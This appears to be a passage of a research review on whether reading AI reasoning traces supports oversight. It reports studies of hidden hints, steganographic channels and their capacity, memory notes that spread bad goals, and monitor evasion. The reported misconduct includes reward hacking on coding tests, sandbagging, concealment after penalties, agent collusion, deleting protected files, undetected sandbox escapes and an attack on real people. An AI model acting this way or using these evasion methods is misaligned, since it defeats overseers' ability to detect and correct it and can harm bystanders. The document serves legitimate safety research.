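Training a model to score well on one test of faithfulness doesn't solve these problems. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that each method for improving faithfulness optimises a particular proxy for it, and that the gains may not carry over to other measures.

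### Incomplete traces and false ones

A hint may influence an answer through the written reasoning even if the reasoning never mentions it. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argued in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, a direct reply to Barez and colleagues, that the hint test wrongly counts incomplete explanations as unfaithful. Any readable account of a network's computation has to leave most of it out.

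They measured how much of a hint's effect passes through the written reasoning. Let $x$ be a question and $x_h$ the same question with a hint. Let $c$ be the trace that the model writes without the hint, and $c_h$ a trace that it writes with the hint but that doesn't mention it. If $p_h$ is the probability that the model gives to the hinted answer, the two effects, averaged over many questions, are

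$$\text{direct}=p_h(x_h,c)-p_h(x,c),\qquad \text{indirect}=p_h(x,c_h)-p_h(x,c).$$

To measure the indirect effect, the researchers remove the hint but keep the trace written with it. Suppose the model gives option C a probability of 10% after its ordinary trace and 40% after the trace written with the hint. The effect through the text is then 30 percentage points, even though the text doesn't mention the hint.

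With the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero in all three small models tested. This weakens the claim that such traces are pure rationalisation, since the written argument helped produce the answer. But the direct effect was generally larger when a metadata tag gave the answer away. For Qwen-3-32B, a reasoning model, the indirect effect of that tag was negative, meaning the trace pushed the model away from the hinted answer.

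Zaman and Srivastava also had models answer each question many times and calculated the chance that at least one of several traces would mention the hint. With the professor hint, that chance approached 90% for one small model after 16 tries but stayed below 50% for the other two. They take the increase as evidence that many traces omit the hint because space is limited, not because they give a false account. They may be right, but a monitor usually reads only the one trace that preceded an action, and if that trace omits the hint, the monitor won't see it, whatever the reason for the omission.

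They used an unreliable AI judge to decide whether a trace mentioned the hint. Its precision was only 36% and its recall was 31%, but their findings held when they looked only at traces without any hint words.

### Simple cues and complex plans

In its reply, METR accepts that traces omit things and asks whether they contain enough to catch the behaviour that matters. It compares a trace to a scratchpad that the model uses when a task requires memory or planning. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites a similar suggestion by Levy and colleagues, who regard the trace as an "externalized computational state" rather than a message to a reader. On this view, researchers learn most from a trace when the model has to use it.

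A model can read a remark that a professor favours option C and make C more likely within a single forward pass, without working anything out. METR therefore built 131 clues of varying difficulty. One of the harder clues was a made-up note from a programmer that gave the answer as the number of characters in a Latin phrase plus 4,002. METR tested which clues required written reasoning by asking each model to decode them immediately. The three clues METR had copied from Anthropic's test were trivial for every model.

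METR paired the clues with math problems that the models had failed in all ten attempts. The answers were whole numbers rather than multiple-choice options, so a correct answer almost certainly came from the clue. In 21,272 runs with clues that required written reasoning, METR found only three in which a model plausibly hid both its use of the clue and the steps it took to decode it.

This result depends on a relaxed definition of faithfulness. Suppose the clue is "7 + 8 × 2", and the model writes that a dream told it to multiply 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. METR counts the trace as faithful under this definition because it shows every step, even though the dream story is false. Even on hard clues, models did not reliably meet the stricter standard, which requires them to acknowledge the clue.

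METR also tested whether a monitor could detect when a model had used a clue. The monitor, OpenAI's o3, received the problem, the trace and the answer, but not the clue. It flagged 99.3% of the runs in which the model had used a clue and 3.8% of those in which it had not. It did almost as well on trivial clues that the models often failed to mention, presumably because an answer to a very hard problem looks suspicious without a real derivation.

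These figures probably overstate how well the monitor works. Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually ignored the clues, so METR needed an unnatural prompt to get models to use them. The runs without clues used easier problems and different prompts, and the monitor may have detected those differences instead of clue use. METR called clue use a "rather strained" stand-in for dangerous behaviour.

Even so, METR's distinction limits what the hint experiments can show about monitoring. An agent that plans to hide a flaw across several files of code has much more to work out than a model that copies a professor's answer. A disclosure rate of 25% for planted hints therefore doesn't mean a monitor would catch only 25% of sabotage attempts. An omitted hint also doesn't show that the model intended to deceive anyone, since it may not have needed to write the hint down.

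The experiments do show that a factor can influence a model's answer without being mentioned in the trace, and that a persuasive argument in the trace may not be what led the model to its answer. Both findings matter most for harms that require no planning. METR's examples are models taking race or sex into account when reviewing a CV, flattering a user, or behaving slightly differently when being tested. METR concedes that such behaviour may leave no sign in the trace.

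The hint experiments can fairly be criticised as artificial, since each plants one known cue and looks for one expected behaviour. But models also contradict themselves without any hints. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes work by Arcuschin and colleagues in which a model may answer yes to both "Is X greater than Y?" and "Is Y greater than X?" The reasoning in at least one of the two traces must be wrong, and the pattern suggests that something other than the stated comparison produced the answers.

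### The argument for examining internal states

Some sceptics conclude that oversight must ultimately rest on a model's internal states. A network may settle on a harmful choice while it reads the prompt, before it writes a single token, and it need not mention the choice later. It could also work on something harmful while it writes about something else. Developers can't solve this by making the model write everything down, because each token requires another forward pass, which involves more unwritten computation. Today's models may be bad at hiding their intentions in this way, but that is a weak basis for trusting much more capable ones.

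The argument identifies a real limit of text, but monitoring a model's internal states has limits too. The probes in *Reasoning Theater* had to identify which of a few known options a model would choose, whereas a probe for sabotage would have to recognise plans that nobody had anticipated or labelled. *Would this change your answer?* tested whether interpretability tools, which analyse a model's internal numbers, help predict how its behaviour would change if someone altered the prompt. On Qwen3-8B, a small model, with reasoning switched on, the tools gave no improvement over reading the transcript. Larger models and better tools may give a different result, but for now the case for monitoring internal states rests more on the weaknesses of written reasoning than on evidence that it works better.

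## The case that feeding text back to models creates an unwatched channel

Supporters and critics of monitoring mostly ask what a reader can learn from a trace. Another concern is that a model can use the text as memory when software feeds it back as input. An AI system could use this memory to keep a plan between steps, leave instructions for a later session or coordinate with copies of itself, while its overseers look at one trace at a time.

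A language model depends on this memory because it keeps nothing between calls. Its parameters stay the same, so the new prompt has to contain anything the model needs from earlier (*Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026). *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) compares the model to someone solving a problem on a whiteboard who loses all memory of it every ten seconds. This person can read the board and add one word in each interval. They would probably write down intermediate results, leave out many of the calculations behind them, and perhaps use abbreviations that nobody else understands.

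The software stores internal numbers, but a standard model would compute the same numbers again from the same text. The text therefore determines everything the model carries forward, even if a reader can't tell from the words what the model will do with them.

### Four ways text comes back

A language feedback loop is any route by which a model's text becomes input to the same model, another model or a later training run.

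| Loop | What persists | Who reads it | What a monitor of one trace misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens within one trace | The words written so far | The same model, before each new token | Results the model didn't write down, and any private meaning in the words |
| Notes, files and tool results | Text in a memory store, on disk or in a summary | The same agent at later steps, or a later session | What happened in the session that produced the text |
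| Messages between agents | Messages and shared records | Agents with other tasks and permissions | The other agents' reasoning |
| Model-written text in later training | Changes to a model's parameters | The training process | The text that caused a new habit |

Within a single trace, the monitor sees all the text that the model sees. When the model reads notes or files from an earlier session, the important reasoning may have happened in that session. *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (Das, Tay and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent with a bad goal could pass it on to a later agent without one. The first agent was given the goal in its prompt but lacked the tools or permissions to act on it. The second agent had a neutral prompt and an unrelated task, and inherited only the first agent's memory.

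In one scenario, the first agent considered a folder of documentation a security risk and left a note about deleting it. The second agent, which had permission to delete files, followed the note and destroyed the team's only copy of its operating instructions. Across 20 scenarios and 11 models, the first agent passed on its bad goal and the second carried it out in 58% of runs when the prompt stated the goal outright, and in 18% when the prompt described only what the first agent cared about. These results show that an agent with no bad goal of its own will sometimes carry out one it finds in its notes. They don't estimate how often this happens unprompted, because the researchers induced the bad goals and some of the explicit prompts told the agent to leave notes.

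Text fed back to a model can also cause harm by omitting something. When an agent's input grows too long, software often replaces the older part with a summary. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) warns that the summary may drop an instruction such as "confirm before acting". A monitor that reads only the later steps wouldn't know that the agent was breaking a rule.

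When agents exchange messages, the reasoning behind a decision can be spread across many traces. One agent proposes a change, another approves it after reading a summary, and a third carries it out. Each trace may look reasonable, but *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that no single log contains the whole chain of reasoning. Agents working on different tasks can also exchange messages. In the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI agents in separate test runs left notes for one another on an improvised message board.

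Later training is the hardest loop to follow, because the text's influence ends up in the parameters. Developers can screen text before they train on it, but Levy and colleagues cite work by Cloud and colleagues (2025) on information in model-written text that people can't see. Models can also influence later training through text that people write. According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), people are picking up models' vocabulary in their own speech and writing, some of which will probably become training data.

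### Unread text and hidden meaning

A channel can go unwatched because nobody reads the text, or because the people who read it don't see what it means. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026), two players in the bluffing game Liar's Bar had a private channel for colluding against the others. They exchanged 1,869 messages over 31 games, calling their bond "unbreakable" and planning against "non-alliance" players so openly that anyone with access to the log could have understood the plot. The remedy for unread text is to keep it and have a monitor read it, across sessions and agents if necessary.

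More reading doesn't solve the problem if the words have a hidden meaning. Roger and Greenblatt (2023), in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, used the term "encoded reasoning" for steps that a model writes in a form that human readers can't understand. Odd wording is not a reliable sign of it. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, note that hidden content can look entirely normal, while strange text may be a harmless by-product of training. They reproduce a strangely worded trace from OpenAI's o3 model and say it is unclear which kind it is. (Steganography is the practice of hiding a message inside an innocent-looking one.)

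Many dangerous notes probably fall between these cases, since a monitor can read and understand a note without recognising the danger. In one set of runs by Das and colleagues, adding an AI auditor that checked the agents' memories reduced how often bad goals spread only from 71% to 34%. A note about removing a folder as a security risk can seem sensible to an auditor that doesn't know the folder is harmless.

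### What a hidden channel needs

A hidden channel works only if the writer and reader share a convention about what the signals mean, the writer has a reason to hide the message, and the reader can decode it.

A shared convention is easiest to develop within one trace, where the same network writes and reads the text. Copies of a model also have an advantage because they have the same parameters. Different models lack that advantage, and Schulz, who set out the two-part safety case for monitoring, suggests that they would naturally converge on human language. Schulz adds that if developers stop training one of the models, it can't learn a new code, so the others have to write in words it already understands. That offers some protection, but *Despite Instructions* (2026) found that some frontier agents could arrive at a shared convention during a task without agreeing on one beforehand.

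A model has little to gain from a secret code if plain words work just as well and nobody objects to them, but monitoring can change that. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that watching agents' communication may push them towards secret codes if the overseer's rules conflict with the agents' goals.

The need for a reader who can decode the message gives overseers a way to detect it. Anwar and colleagues reason that agents hide information in order to achieve something, so it must eventually affect what the reader does. They compare the suspected reader, $R$, with a trusted model, $S$, that is about as capable but doesn't know the code. If $U^{+}$ is a model's success rate on a task when it sees the message and $U^{-}$ its success rate without the message, the gap is

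$$\Delta=(U_R^{+}-U_R^{-})-(U_S^{+}-U_S^{-}).$$

If a message raises the suspected reader's success rate from 40% to 70%, but the trusted model's only from 40% to 50%, the gap of 20 percentage points shows that the suspected reader got something from the message that the trusted model didn't.

This test has the advantage that nobody has to decipher the code. But its result depends on the choice of trusted model, because a weaker model may get less from a message only because it understands the ordinary content less well. The result also depends on the task, so the test would miss a signal that matters only in some other situation.

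### How much text can hide

Hidden content can't exceed the freedom of choice in the text that carries it. If only one wording is possible, the wording can't convey anything extra. Ryabko and Ryabko (2008), in *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems*, give the theoretical limit as the text's Shannon entropy, a measure of how unpredictable it is. For a single choice among options with probabilities $p_i$, the entropy in bits is

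$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i.$$

A choice between two equally natural words has an entropy of 1 bit. Fifty such choices can carry at most 50 bits. That is enough to select one of about $10^{15}$ signals agreed in advance, but far less than the few thousand bits in a page of reasoning. If one word in each pair is the natural choice 90% of the time, the entropy falls to 0.47 bits per choice, or about 23 bits for all fifty.

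*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) reports that known methods for hiding messages in model-written text can almost reach this limit if nobody alters the text. Rewording the text removes much of the hidden content. Roger and Greenblatt found that, under the right conditions, paraphrasing left even their best encoding schemes with no more than 3 bits per kilobyte. At that rate, a page of 3,000 characters would hold at most about 9 bits, enough to select one of 512 signals.

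A page with fifty free word choices can therefore hide a choice among existing plans much more easily than it can hide a detailed new plan. Sometimes that is enough, since telling a partner whether to go ahead takes only one bit. More text can also hide more information. A thousand such pages could hide up to 50,000 bits, enough for ten or more pages of reasoning. And this limit doesn't apply to plans that agents write openly in files that nobody reads.

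### Harm without secrecy

A feedback loop can also do harm when there is no hidden message and no bad goal. Pan and colleagues studied this in 2024 and called it in-context reward hacking. Ordinary reward hacking happens in training, when a model learns to exploit flaws in how developers score it. In-context reward hacking happens without any change to the model's parameters. The model acts, sees the result and tries to do better, and its behaviour gets worse in some way the instructions didn't mention. In their experiments, a GPT-4 agent trying to increase engagement with its tweets made them more toxic, and a GPT-3.5 agent tried to delete protected files to finish its task.

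Wan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LCO*, repeated the tweet test on four models, all now old. Toxicity tended to rise over successive rounds in 55% of GPT-3.5's runs, 76% of GPT-4's, 69% of Qwen2.5-72B's and 85% of Llama-3.1-405B's. The GPT-3.5 figure is not much above the 50% that random variation would produce, but the other three are harder to explain by chance. GPT-4's figure fell to 37% when the researchers had it list possible safety constraints before starting and then choose among several versions of each tweet. The original instructions were to seek engagement and didn't mention toxicity.

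The feedback can also be wrong. In *COBALT*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave coding models incorrect test results. In one example, a model wrote a correct program. After feedback that the program had failed a test with a wrong expected answer, the model changed it to pass that test. The new version failed most of the valid tests. Both open-weight and proprietary models abandoned correct programs in this way.

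The most worrying recent evidence comes from notes that agents write for their own future sessions. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) had agents do minor coding chores, such as deleting an outdated to-do file, for a user who told them to stop asking for confirmation. The agents then wrote their notes. Of the 599 notes that the researchers rated for scope, 93% recorded a broader permission than the user had given. For example, "No need to check with me" about a clean-up could become a general rule against asking for confirmation.

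In later sessions, the researchers gave the agents simulated high-stakes tasks, such as a payment of $1.2 million to an unverified account. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 skipped a necessary check in less than 1% of runs without notes and in 35% to 81% of runs with them, depending on the model and the type of task. Badly written notes were only part of the cause, because agents that received the original conversation instead, with the user's exact words, still skipped the check in 10% to 60% of runs.

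Notes from other harmless sessions caused different problems. When given notes from sessions in which users had asked for kindness at a painful time, Sonnet 4.6 preferred the user's poem to a better one 55% of the time, up from 21%. In other sessions, agents that had properly updated outdated software tests noted that failing tests should be changed. When given these notes, Opus 4.8 cheated on 74% of the tasks in a benchmark where the tests contradict the instructions, up from 29%. Claude Fable 5 was barely affected.

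The researchers chose later tasks where the old preference was sure to be wrong and loaded the notes into every session, so rates in everyday use are probably lower. But a filter for malicious content would have found nothing in these notes, and a monitor looking for deception might see only an agent following its user's wishes. Checking how broadly a note is worded doesn't solve the problem either, because Liang and colleagues found that breadth didn't consistently predict unsafe actions.

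### Language as a readable bottleneck

Advocates of monitoring reasonably reply that a system has to keep its state somewhere, and that language is a much better place for it than internal numbers. To carry a result forward in text, a model has to compress a large set of internal numbers into words from a fixed vocabulary. Schulz argues that this bottleneck makes monitoring possible, since people can read words far more easily than they can interpret the numbers. Feeding the numbers straight back into the network would preserve more information and make the whole process easier to train, so developers have a reason to remove the bottleneck, as recurrent depth partly does.

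Agents can also bypass language by sending one another internal numbers. *Beyond tokens* (2026) estimates that such messages carry a thousand to ten thousand times as much information per step as words, but acknowledges that people can read ordinary language immediately. It describes a compromise in which agents use language for final answers and justifications and exchange numbers in between. This compromise is poor for oversight because agents may form a plan in the part that nobody can read. A better test, proposed in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, is whether a person can audit any new code that agents use with one another.

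An operator can also search, delete or reword text. When Das and colleagues took away the agents' memory tool, the agents wrote their goals to ordinary files in 74% of sessions, and later agents carried out the goals in 11% of runs. Removing the tool did not stop agents from passing on their goals, but an operator could still have inspected the files. A system that passed its state along as internal numbers would leave no readable record.

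The reply is persuasive as a comparison between text and internal numbers, but it doesn't show that anyone is reading the text or that the words will keep their ordinary meaning. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* counts text as a readable bottleneck if the model started out with natural language, its developers haven't added new symbols to its output, and they haven't modified it to treat the tokens as some other kind of data. Redwood Research chose these fairly permissive conditions to single out worrying design changes, and didn't try to define how much reinforcement learning would make text unreadable. A model could therefore meet all three conditions while its use of words gradually drifted from ours.

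## How much reading the reasoning adds to watching actions

An agent does harm through its actions, and a monitor can usually read a complete log of them, including the commands the agent ran and the files it changed. Adding the reasoning makes each transcript longer and more expensive to check, and commits developers to leaving the reasoning alone during training. The reasoning is worth including only if it helps the monitor catch misbehaviour it would otherwise miss.

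Reading the reasoning could help when a command has both an innocent and a guilty explanation. For example, an agent that skips a slow test may be saving time or hiding a failure. The reasoning could also help when the misbehaviour involves no unusual action, as when a model deliberately fails an exam question by writing down a wrong answer.

### Types of monitor and types of error

Researchers compare monitors that see different parts of a run. A CoT-only monitor reads only the reasoning trace. An action-only monitor reads the agent's commands, their results and the final answer. A full-context monitor reads everything. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, OpenAI, December 2025) describes full-context monitoring as the version people generally use in practice. It treats the action-only monitor as a baseline for how well oversight would work if models stopped reasoning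 in text. The gap in performance between the full-context and action-only monitors shows how much the trace adds.

Recall is the share of bad runs that a monitor flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of innocent runs that it flags. The operator who has to deal with the flags also cares about precision, the share of flags that are right. Precision depends on how rare bad runs are. If a fraction $p$ of runs are bad, and the monitor has recall $r$ and false-positive rate $f$, then

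$$\text{precision}=\frac{rp}{rp+f(1-p)}.$$

Suppose a monitor has 95% recall and a false-positive rate of 1%, and one run in 10,000 is bad. A million runs include 100 bad ones, of which the monitor flags 95. It also flags 9,999 of the other 999,900 runs, so fewer than 1% of its flags are correct. For half of them to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.01%.

Such a monitor can still be useful, because it narrows a million runs down to about 10,000 that contain nearly all the bad ones. A slower second check that kept 95% of the bad runs and cleared 99% of the innocent ones would leave about 90 bad runs and 100 innocent ones, which people could read. This assumes the two checks make unrelated mistakes, which is optimistic if both use similar models that read the same misleading text.

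A fair comparison between monitors holds the false-positive rate fixed. If an action-only monitor caught 60 of 100 bad runs at a 1% false-positive rate, and a monitor that also read the reasoning caught 95 at the same rate, reading the reasoning would add 35 catches without adding false alarms.

### Cheating on coding tests

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (March 2025), reports an early measurement from OpenAI's own training runs. The agent, which the paper doesn't name, was then the company's most advanced model, ahead of o3-mini on hard reasoning tasks. Training rewarded it for writing code that passed a set of tests. The agent found a bug that let it exit before all the tests had run, and a way to make the testing software skip tests. Both tricks spread to nearly every training environment.

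Each trick left distinctive text in the code, so the researchers could find the cases with a simple search and use them to score two monitors. Both monitors were GPT-4o, a weaker model than the agent, and both had the same instructions.

| | Action-only monitor | Full-context monitor |
|---|---:|---:|
| Recall, exiting early | 40% | 93% |
| Recall, skipping tests | 80% | 97% |
| Recall, both tricks together | 60% | 95% |
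| Approximate precision | 81% | 77% |

The better monitor, which Baker and colleagues called a "CoT monitor", saw the actions as well as the reasoning. It also flagged more runs overall. Judging from the precision figures, for every 1,000 uses of the two tricks, the action-only monitor raised about 140 other flags and the full-context monitor about 280. Some of those extra flags were probably correct, because the monitors were looking for any kind of cheating and the search recognised only two. But the researchers did not hold the false-positive rate fixed, so part of the gain in recall may have come from flagging more readily.

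The action-only monitor missed 40% of the cases, even though the evidence was in the code it saw and a text search could have found it. The trace probably helped because GPT-4o could learn from it which line mattered and why the agent had written it. For tricks developers already know about, a text search takes less compute and is more reliable than either monitor. The trace is more valuable for tricks that nobody has thought to search for.

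The full-context monitor also found some of those. It caught agents writing placeholder code where the tests were weak, recovering reference solutions from files that developers had forgotten to delete, and replacing the parts of a software library that checked their work. Baker and colleagues could not calculate recall for these cheats because nobody had a full list of them. They reported finding few cheats that the monitor missed, but they would not have known about any that fooled both them and the monitor.

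In a separate experiment, GPT-4o monitored a less capable agent by reading only its reasoning trace. The monitor's recall approached 100% as training went on, because the agent cheated more and more openly. The agent had no reason to hide its plans at first, but it learned to conceal them when the researchers began to penalise it for what the monitor found.

### Tests in which researchers know what happened

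Researchers could establish afterwards what the agent had done in the coding tricks. They can't directly check many other properties, such as whether a remark in the prompt influenced the model. Guan and colleagues built three kinds of test that avoid this problem.

An intervention test changes one thing about the model's situation and checks whether its behaviour changes. In one example, the model answers a cybersecurity question, and some runs include a warning that the company won't deploy it if it turns out to have advanced cybersecurity knowledge. If the model does worse with the warning, the warning must be the reason, and a monitor should be able to find reasoning about it. One model wrote "So choose C to be wrong. Do it." A single wrong answer could be an ordinary mistake, so the test has to compare many runs. The monitor is always told that the warning was present, even when it wasn't,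 so its instructions don't reveal which runs included it.

A process test uses a problem that has only a few routes to the right answer. If every correct solution needs one of a few theorems, a model that answers correctly must have used one of them, and the monitor has to find it.

In an outcome-property test, the result shows what the model did. For example, a model might receive a coding task that nobody can complete honestly. If its program passes the tests anyway, the model must have cheated, and the monitor looks for evidence of the decision to cheat.

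The study scores monitors with the formula

$$\text{g-mean}^2=\text{TPR}\times\text{TNR},$$

where TPR, the true-positive rate, is recall, and TNR, the true-negative rate, is the share of innocent runs that the monitor leaves alone. A monitor that flips a coin scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. One that flags everything scores zero. (The intervention tests use an adapted version.)

This score doesn't depend on how often the model misbehaves, so researchers can use it to compare a model that cheats often with one that cheats rarely. For the same reason, it doesn't measure what share of flags will be right. The monitor with 95% recall and 1% false positives scores 0.94, although more than 99% of its flags are wrong when one run in 10,000 is bad.

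GPT-5, used as the monitor, got middling results across the suite when it read only the actions. It did much better when it read only the reasoning trace, at every level of reasoning effort tested, and generally did best when it read everything. Some of this gap comes from the choice of tests. For example, a monitor that sees only a final answer has little evidence of whether the model used a particular theorem. The trace would probably add less for a harm that takes many visible steps.

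Longer reasoning traces were generally easier to monitor. Guan and colleagues also compared large models that reasoned briefly with smaller ones that reasoned for longer, and found that the smaller model could match the larger one's ability while being easier to monitor. This fits the argument that models reveal more when they have to write more. A developer could therefore make a system easier to oversee by choosing a smaller model and letting it think longer, but this would use more computing in total. The researchers call this extra computing a "monitorability tax".

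A weak monitor did better when it reasoned for longer about a strong agent's run, and the extra reasoning helped more when the monitor could read the agent's trace. In a preliminary experiment, asking the agent follow-up questions and showing the monitor the agent's new reasoning also helped substantially in many of the tests. OpenAI's models tended to score higher on monitorability than other companies' models on the tests that needed no tools. But monitorability also depends on the monitor, not only on the model being monitored, and an OpenAI monitor could be better at reading OpenAI traces.

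These results may not carry over to dangerous behaviour. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) points out that earlier work, including the theorem test, relied on harmless stand-ins. Guan and colleagues included harmless tests because well-behaved models may misbehave too rarely to show how well monitors catch misbehaviour. They found some support for using results on these tests as a guide to misbehaviour in the models of that time. Still, a model may have strong reason to hide sabotage, unlike its choice of theorem.

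Guan and colleagues did not find the trends they had measured up to December 2025 particularly worrying, but they warned that monitors that could read only actions or short traces would often miss what they were looking for. Eleven months later, OpenAI concluded that its models will become harder to monitor through their traces as they become more intelligent.

### Agents with a second task

In METR's evaluations of January 2026, which come closer to sabotage, an agent tries to complete a second task without attracting attention. There were six official tasks and nine second tasks, which ranged from counting the odd numbers in a short list to installing software with a severe security flaw. With the false-positive rate set at 5%, monitors that saw only GPT-5's actions caught, on average, 52% of the runs in which it completed the second task. When they could also read its reasoning, they caught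 80%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, METR had only summaries of the reasoning, and reading them raised the catch rate from 72% to 78%.

METR originally reported a gain of more than 50 percentage points for GPT-5, but in July 2026 it corrected this to 28 points, which is still large. Accounts based on the first version overstate the effect.

The transcripts suggest where the benefit of reading the reasoning comes from. A GPT-5 monitor caught nearly every run with a longer, more obvious second task, such as running a vulnerability scanner. It mostly failed when the agent had done most of the second task in its reasoning and only had to slip a short answer into a file of notes, because without the reasoning trace the monitor saw just one unremarkable line.

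METR therefore wants future tests to separate two abilities. If an agent has to change something in its environment, such as giving itself extra permissions, a perfect action-only monitor should always be able to detect the change. The agent's actions may contain no evidence if it only has to work something out. Sandbagging is an example of this second case, because a wrong answer can look the same whether the agent failed deliberately or was unable to answer correctly.

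Monitors also noticed suspicious actions but found innocent explanations for them. When an agent downloaded and ran a tool for finding security holes, GPT-4o, as the monitor, concluded that this might be part of the agent's official task of extracting a secret. A statement of intent in the agent's reasoning would have shown whether it was.

Detection improved with the monitor's capability and declined with the agent's. When monitors couldn't read the reasoning, agents tended to escape notice more often the further their abilities exceeded the monitor's. This is a problem for developers who want to use an older, better understood model to watch a newer one.

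Including the trace also had a drawback, because it made some transcripts too long for older monitors to process. METR counted those runs as unflagged. GPT-3.5 Turbo couldn't process 23% of runs. Splitting long transcripts into pieces should fix this.

The results are rough. Only about six of the 120 innocent runs determine the 5% cut-off, and in the worst cases the resulting uncertainty spanned around 50 percentage points. METR also hadn't trained the agents for this kind of task or tried to bring out their best performance, and most of them behaved quite suspiciously. Agents with more practice might do better against either kind of monitor.

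### Results from newer models

Some newer models' reasoning is harder to monitor than their predecessors'. OpenAI reported a significant drop in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra, and Google DeepMind acknowledged that its Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than earlier versions, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article about tests by the UK AI Security Institute. The traces are still of some use, because OpenAI also found that Astra agents' reasoning remained transparent when they tried to tamper with the records of their own runs and to weaken the monitoring of the company's internal work.

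The institute's researchers asked models to break out of simulated sandboxes, isolated environments that limit what a model can reach and do, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 got out without triggering an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out. The figure was below 15% for models tested earlier and 32% for a newer model code-named DERWENT, whose developer the institute did not disclose.

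The 45% figure leaves out the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try. It escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The 45% figure is more relevant to a model that has already decided to break out, and the 16% figure to how often Mythos 5.2 would escape unnoticed when asked. The institute tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, so neither figure describes the public product.

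The 45% counts only attempts in which the model both escapes and avoids an alarm. The rise from earlier models could therefore reflect greater skill at escaping as well as at avoiding alarms. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions. This is consistent with METR's results, since long sequences of actions give a monitor more evidence.

The monitor did not read any reasoning, so the test can't show how many of the missed escapes the trace would have revealed. It does show that watching actions alone is becoming less effective. In the institute's technical report, Taylor and colleagues concluded that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are declining, some faster than the institute had expected.

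### Judging an argument or only its conclusion

*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes three ways monitoring a trace can fail. The trace may leave out the relevant information, it may be impossible to understand, or the monitor may misjudge clear text. In most experiments so far, the monitor only had to spot an admission, such as a plan to skip the tests. The task is harder when the trace contains a bad argument that the action is acceptable.

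In July 2026, during one of the UK institute's cybersecurity evaluations, Claude Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they rely on, against real people unconnected to the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model frequently reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. A monitor that accepted the model's reasoning would have concluded that the attack was a harmless exercise.

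In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) tested whether monitors can check an argument at all. They had three frontier models write numbered, step-by-step solutions to 79 hard physics questions. Of the 237 solutions, 130 were correct throughout, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 reached the right answer despite a mistake in the steps. Eight AI models, one of which had also written a third of the solutions, then looked for errors.

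Without an answer key, the monitors averaged 64% on balanced accuracy, which is the average of recall and the share of sound solutions that they left alone. Guessing would score 50%. The monitors varied widely. Claude Fable 5 flagged 73% of the flawed solutions and only 4% of the sound ones. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the highest recall, flagging 97% of the flawed solutions, but it also flagged 92% of the sound ones. Under the formula that Guan and colleagues use, Fable 5 would score 0.70, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash would score 0.08, which is well below the score for guessing.

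When the researchers gave the monitors the correct answer, average balanced accuracy rose to 80%. But nearly all the improvement in finding errors came from solutions with a wrong answer, where recall rose by 30 percentage points. There, a monitor could infer that the solution contained an error by comparing the two answers. On solutions that reached the right answer despite a mistake, recall fell by 8 points, a change small enough to be chance. The researchers had explicitly warned the monitors that a correct answer doesn't guarantee sound reasoning.

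Yeadon and colleagues then gave monitors false answers for the same solutions. When a solution's own wrong answer was presented as the known correct one, seven monitors flagged 66 percentage points fewer of these flawed solutions than when they had the true answer, and 39 points fewer than when they had no answer. In 177 cases, a monitor had earlier identified the exact faulty step without help, but monitors passed 98 of these when given the false answer. When a sound solution was paired with a false answer, flags rose by 58 points, and in 83% of the newly flagged cases the monitor blamed an intermediate step even though the argument was sound.

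The strongest monitors were no less vulnerable to false answer keys. Fable 5 flagged 83% of the wrong solutions when it had no answer key, but 19% when it was given a false one that agreed with them.

An experiment that gives its monitor the right answer can therefore make the monitor look much better at checking reasoning than it is. Outside experiments, a monitor could be misled in a similar way when an agent tampers with a set of tests and its program passes them. The test results agree with the agent's account, and a monitor that gives those results too much weight may stop looking for the fault.

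The study provides less evidence about how monitors would handle a deliberately misleading argument. Of the 24 solutions with right answers, only two had a serious flaw in the reasoning that supported the answer, and the rest contained slips that didn't affect it. All the errors were ordinary mistakes, not attempts to mislead a monitor.

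## How much models can work out without writing it down

The argument from necessity holds only for tasks that are too hard for a model to do without writing out its reasoning. To estimate that limit, researchers calculate how many successive steps a network's design allows between one readable token and the next, and they test how much models still get right when they must answer without written reasoning. The number of steps has grown slowly. Models' ability to answer without written reasoning also grew slowly until OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

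### The longest unreadable chain

Counting layers only roughly shows how many steps a network can take, because one layer may involve more successive operations than another. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) breaks networks down into elementary operations on one or two numbers and counts each as one step. Its measure, opaque serial depth, is the length of the longest chain of these steps that doesn't pass through anything a person can read.

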